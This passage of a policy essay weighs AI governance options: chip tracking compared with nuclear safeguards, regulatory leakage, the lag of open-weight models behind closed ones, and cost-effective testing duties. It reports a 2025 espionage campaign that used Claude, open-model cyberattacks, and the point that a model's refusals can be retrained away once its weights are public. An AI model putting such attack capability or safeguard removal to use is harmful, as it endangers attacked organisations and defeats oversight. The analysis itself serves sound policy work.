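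AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, that Chinese manufacturers will catch up in time, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. The smuggling argument is the weakest of the three. The smuggling happened under export controls that gave China no reason to cooperate, and nuclear smuggling didn't make nuclear safeguards worthless. Uranium itself isn't very scarce either. Many countries have deposits, and the hard part is enriching it, which takes specialised equipment, as making chips does.

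The point about algorithms is much stronger. A significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades because the physics doesn't change, but better training methods keep weakening any limit on computation, and inspectors would struggle to judge by how much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

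A ban on military AI alone would probably fail because there is no clear line between military and civilian AI, but this matters less for a limit on all large training runs. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for tracking chips and large data centres. It offers little help with models that people have already trained and copied.

Even keeping a record of advanced chips will get harder with time. As long as a handful of factories outside China make the world's most advanced chips, a record of their shipments could cover most of the supply. Once China can produce comparable chips in large numbers, a complete record will also require inspectors inside Chinese factories, and Chinese leaders will have to decide what else those inspectors might see.

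## Open models, small developers and criminal groups

Even a complete record of chips would leave many people who build or use AI outside the rules. Some, such as a university laboratory that trains a small model, obey the law but fall below its thresholds. Others, such as a gang that uses a model to break into hospital computers, ignore the law. Lowering the threshold in response to the gang would create more paperwork for the laboratory without stopping the gang.

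| Party | Why frontier rules miss it | What could reach it | Why ordinary duties fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up or university | It uses too little computation or earns too little | Cheap tests, with further duties if a model proves dangerous | The fixed costs are large compared with its budget |
| Publisher of open-weight models | It is below the threshold or in another country | Tests before publication | It can't monitor users or recall copies |
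| Company that reorganises to avoid a threshold | It stays within the letter of the law | Rules that count affiliates and modified models | It can reorganise again |
| Criminal group or foreign spies | They ignore the law | Controls on suppliers and accounts, police work and better defences | They don't register or file reports |

### How mortgage lending left the banks

Leakage often involves no lawbreaking. After the financial crisis, American banks had to hold more capital and accept closer supervision. Lenders that take no deposits, which economists call shadow banks, escaped most of these rules. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found that shadow banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

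To find out why, the team compared local markets. Banks cut their lending most where the new rules affected them most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In the team's model of the mortgage market, regulation accounted for about 60 per cent of the shadow banks' growth and better technology for about 30 per cent. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, but the local comparison supports the conclusion that regulation was a major cause.

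A rule can still reduce total risk when there is leakage. Suppose a rule removes 100 units of risky lending from banks and 60 units reappear elsewhere. Total risk falls by 40 units if the new lenders are as careful as the banks, but rises by 20 if each of their loans is twice as risky, because the 60 units then count as 120. Regulators therefore need to know how careful the new lenders are as well as how much they lend.

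Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied American guidance on loans to companies that already had heavy debts. The guidance reduced this lending by large banks, and some of it moved to other lenders. The study found no sign that these lenders had laxer standards, but the lenders borrowed more from banks afterwards, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. Their dependence on bank credit also gave regulators a way to reach them.

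AI companies may respond to thresholds in a similar way. Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that companies reorganise to avoid thresholds and that risks move to parties that are harder to observe. The argument is plausible, but Paz's data concern engineering students who drop out of university, so they don't show how much AI development has moved to such parties.

### The A. Q. Khan network

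Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network is an example of a group that tried to evade the law. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and obtained designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He later ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

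The network divided the work among several countries. A trading company in Dubai handled orders, a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts, and engineers and middlemen in Europe and South Africa supplied other equipment. The Malaysian company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared it of wrongdoing. Nuclear inspectors, who mainly checked what governments declared, had little chance of finding a private workshop in a country with no weapons programme.

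In October 2003 Western authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes two months later and revealed much of what it knew about the network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which places duties on governments rather than smugglers. Every state must not help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against such attempts. It must also secure the relevant materials, guard its borders and control exports. The resolution binds all UN members, including those that never joined the weapons treaties.

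More than 180 of the 193 members have submitted at least one report to the committee that oversees the resolution. The committee's reviews found that states had passed more laws over time but that many gaps remained, for example in controls on biological materials, financing and goods in transit. Malaysia passed a comprehensive law on strategic exports only in 2010. In 2022 the Security Council extended the committee's mandate by ten years.

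These reports are weak evidence of compliance, because a government can describe a law that its customs officers rarely enforce. The resolution sets no penalty for noncompliance, and poorer states may lack trained staff. Still, the resolution gives governments a common minimum standard and a way to ask for help.

A similar resolution on AI could require each state to control the developers, chip dealers and cloud companies on its territory. These controls would have to take effect before a model is finished, because a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Nuclear export controls can work later, since a centrifuge plant needs thousands of precision parts that customs officers can seize.

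### How far open models trail closed ones

A powerful open-weight model can give a criminal group abilities that it could never have developed itself. Restrictions on closed models are therefore useful only until open models catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It used an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better.

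Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It used a generous standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When an open model had to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so Kimi could be slightly better or clearly worse.

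Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. And closed developers don't always release their best models, so the index leaves out some of the most capable systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a more specific estimate for cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

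The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a technically trained beginner could do to those for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The second test used simulated company networks in which a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. One network had about 20 computers and required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

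AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October finding that open models trailed by six to seven months on cyber abilities. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, estimated DeepSeek V4's overall lag at eight months.

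The lag also depends on the ability being measured. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a ranking of website-design coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, found it well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A regulator concerned about cyberattacks should use the lag on cyber tasks instead of an average across all abilities.

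### Open models below the compute thresholds

Compute thresholds may miss capable open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which is below the EU's threshold and far below California's. The model scored 148.2 on the index. xAI's closed Grok 4 scored 147.4, although xAI used an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train it, about 86 times as many. That estimate is speculative, but even if it were four times too high, Grok 4 would still be above California's threshold.

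A lower compute threshold would not solve the problem by itself. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10^24 operations, almost as many as Kimi K2.5, but scored only 140.8. A threshold that covered Kimi K2.5 and excluded gpt-oss-120b would have to fall in the narrow gap between them, and the next improvement in training methods would make it useless. The European Commission can already classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and this power suits capable open models better.

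### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

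No frontier law would have persuaded this group to register or report its plans, but the group depended on accounts with a commercial provider, Anthropic. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September, investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and warned the affected organisations and the authorities. It therefore learned about the attackers' conduct without any government having required the attackers to disclose it.

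Account controls did not prevent the first break-ins, and a banned group can open new accounts under false names. The public report of the case comes from Anthropic, which gave outside researchers few technical details for checking it. The case also doesn't show how many other groups go unnoticed, because the public hears only about those that a provider catches.

A group can also switch to an open model. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike reported in autumn 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers ran the model on their own computers, DeepSeek had no accounts to close and no way to see what they were doing.

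### How much delay a one-sided rule buys

Suppose closed developers are ready to release models with a dangerous ability, but a rule makes them wait 12 months. The rule does not cover open models, which trail closed ones by 4 months, so after 4 months somebody publishes an open model with the same ability. The rule has delayed public access by 4 months, and the remaining 8 months of the wait add no further delay.

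The rule does even less to prevent misuse. Without it, closed models with filters and account checks would have arrived in month 0, and an open model without these protections would have followed in month 4. The rule delays the closed models, which are safer, but the open model still arrives in month 4.

This assumes that holding back closed developers doesn't slow open ones. In reality, publishers of open models can train them on the answers of closed models, a method known as distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. If L is the normal lag and s is the share of the hold that passes on to open developers, the open model arrives in month:

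L + 12 × s

The table shows how the result changes. A negative number means that the ability arrives sooner than it would have without the rule.

| Assumption | Open model arrives | Delay before the public has access | Delay before anyone can run it without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of 4 months, open developers unaffected | Month 4 | 4 months | None |
| Lag of 7 months, open developers unaffected | Month 7 | 7 months | None |
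| Lag of 4 months, a quarter of the hold passes on | Month 7 | 7 months | 3 months |
| Lag of 4 months, the whole hold passes on | Month 16 | 12 months | 12 months |
| New customers and money cut the lag from 4 months to 3 | Month 3 | 3 months | −1 month |
| The rule also covers the leading open developers, and the next one trails by 10 months | Month 10 | 10 months | 6 months |

A longer lag doesn't delay unprotected copies, because they would have arrived late anyway. The rule delays them only if it slows open developers, either directly or by depriving them of closed models to learn from. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of a hold would carry over to open models, so claiming that a 12-month hold provides 12 months of safety means assuming the most favourable case.

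The hold can also do harm if it applies to defenders. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", when people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before others get similar abilities without safeguards. Denying defenders access would waste this time, but they can still use it if they are given vetted access, as in Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.

Defenders have a lot to do in those few months of warning, and a company that needs months to install updates gains little from them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 per release.

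### Reaching publishers and suppliers

One reply to the leakage argument is that the publishers of leading open models are identifiable. Training at the frontier still needs a large cluster, and the companies that do it have offices and staff and are subject to governments. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Criminals can copy an open model, but usually only after a known developer has trained it.

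Some of these companies have begun to restrict their models. In 2026 Alibaba released its latest flagship model without its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. Ding and Anderson link these changes to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The proposal was still a draft, and the companies could reverse the changes, but this is evidence that China's government can influence open developers over whom American and European laws have little power.

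In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for deciding whether the public may download its future models. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approving a model for online use will not automatically allow the company to publish its weights. DeepSeek will test models intended for download with the online service's protections switched off, because downloaded copies don't include them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

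This is a sensible test, though a stricter one would also let testers retrain the model to remove its refusals, which AISI considers easy for someone who has the weights. The policy also sets stricter requirements as a model approaches the best available systems in each area. If DeepSeek relied only on this comparison, it could publish a model because rivals had improved, even though the model was as dangerous as before. The comparison makes more sense if defenders have used the intervening time well.

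Governments can also regulate suppliers. Cloud companies can check customers, and chip makers can track where their products go. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work on open models too, but only at the right chokepoints. Resolution 1540 takes the same approach, reaching smugglers through the factories, ports and banks they use.

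Controls on suppliers work much better against training models than against using them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A rule strict enough to stop criminals from running such models would have to cover millions of ordinary computers. Governments can use chip controls to slow the development of new dangerous open models, but they mostly have to rely on police work and better defences against those already released.

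### What open models do for defenders and researchers

Restrictions on publication would also deprive law-abiding people of something useful. AISI lists several benefits of open models. Users can run them without sending private data to a provider, adapt them to specific tasks, and rely on a version that nobody can alter or discontinue. Safety researchers can study the weights directly, which closed developers seldom allow outsiders to do.

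Open models have also helped defend against real attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

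Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the defender. Hugging Face has expert engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, while a small hospital may have nobody who can. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish policies that strengthen defence from those that weaken attackers, and warn that restricting offensive abilities may damage useful ones. A government that allows capable open models therefore has to help weak defenders too, for instance by paying for hospitals to update old systems.

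The debate over open models is partly commercial. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that closed American laboratories lobby against open models because they see them as a competitive threat, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells closed models, opposes blanket bans on open-weight models, as does Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both open and closed models.

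An American licensing rule would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include protections for speech anyway. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and courts to review their decisions promptly. A licence for model weights could follow the same procedure. The government would have to name the dangerous capability and show its evidence within a fixed time, so that officials couldn't block a model by delaying.

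### Why uniform duties favour large firms

Small developers complain that uniform rules protect the companies that can most easily afford them. The complaint is strongest for fixed costs, which are the same for companies of every size. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $2 million a year on audits, legal advice and reports. A company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.005 per cent of it. One with $60 million would spend 3.3 per cent, and a start-up with $4 million would spend half.

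European privacy law provides some evidence that this can change a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied outside companies that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, because websites were more likely to drop small ones. The number of suppliers that websites used returned to its earlier level by the end of the year, so part of the effect was temporary.

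The frontier laws in California and New York already exempt small companies from most duties. The complaint about burdens on small developers applies more to proposals that would lower the thresholds to catch open models. Imposing full duties on every developer that trains a model with more than, say, 10^24 operations would cover Kimi K2.5, but it would also cover many older or weaker models and still do nothing about a criminal who had downloaded a copy.

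A cheaper design uses compute only to decide who has to take a test. Suppose 200 developers are above the low threshold, a standard test costs $50,000, and 5 of them turn out to have a dangerous model and must spend $2 million each on safeguards. The cost of the two designs would be:

uniform duties: 200 × $2 million = $400 million

test first: 200 × $50,000 + 5 × $2 million = $20 million

A government could also pay for the $10 million of tests, which would remove most of the burden on universities and start-ups. The saving depends on how good the test is, because a dangerous model that passes would escape further duties and its developer could publish the weights. Testers should therefore use a sensitive test first and examine doubtful models again before publication. If the first test sent 20 harmless models to a second test at $500,000 each, the total would rise to $30 million, still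 far less than the cost of imposing full duties on all 200 developers.
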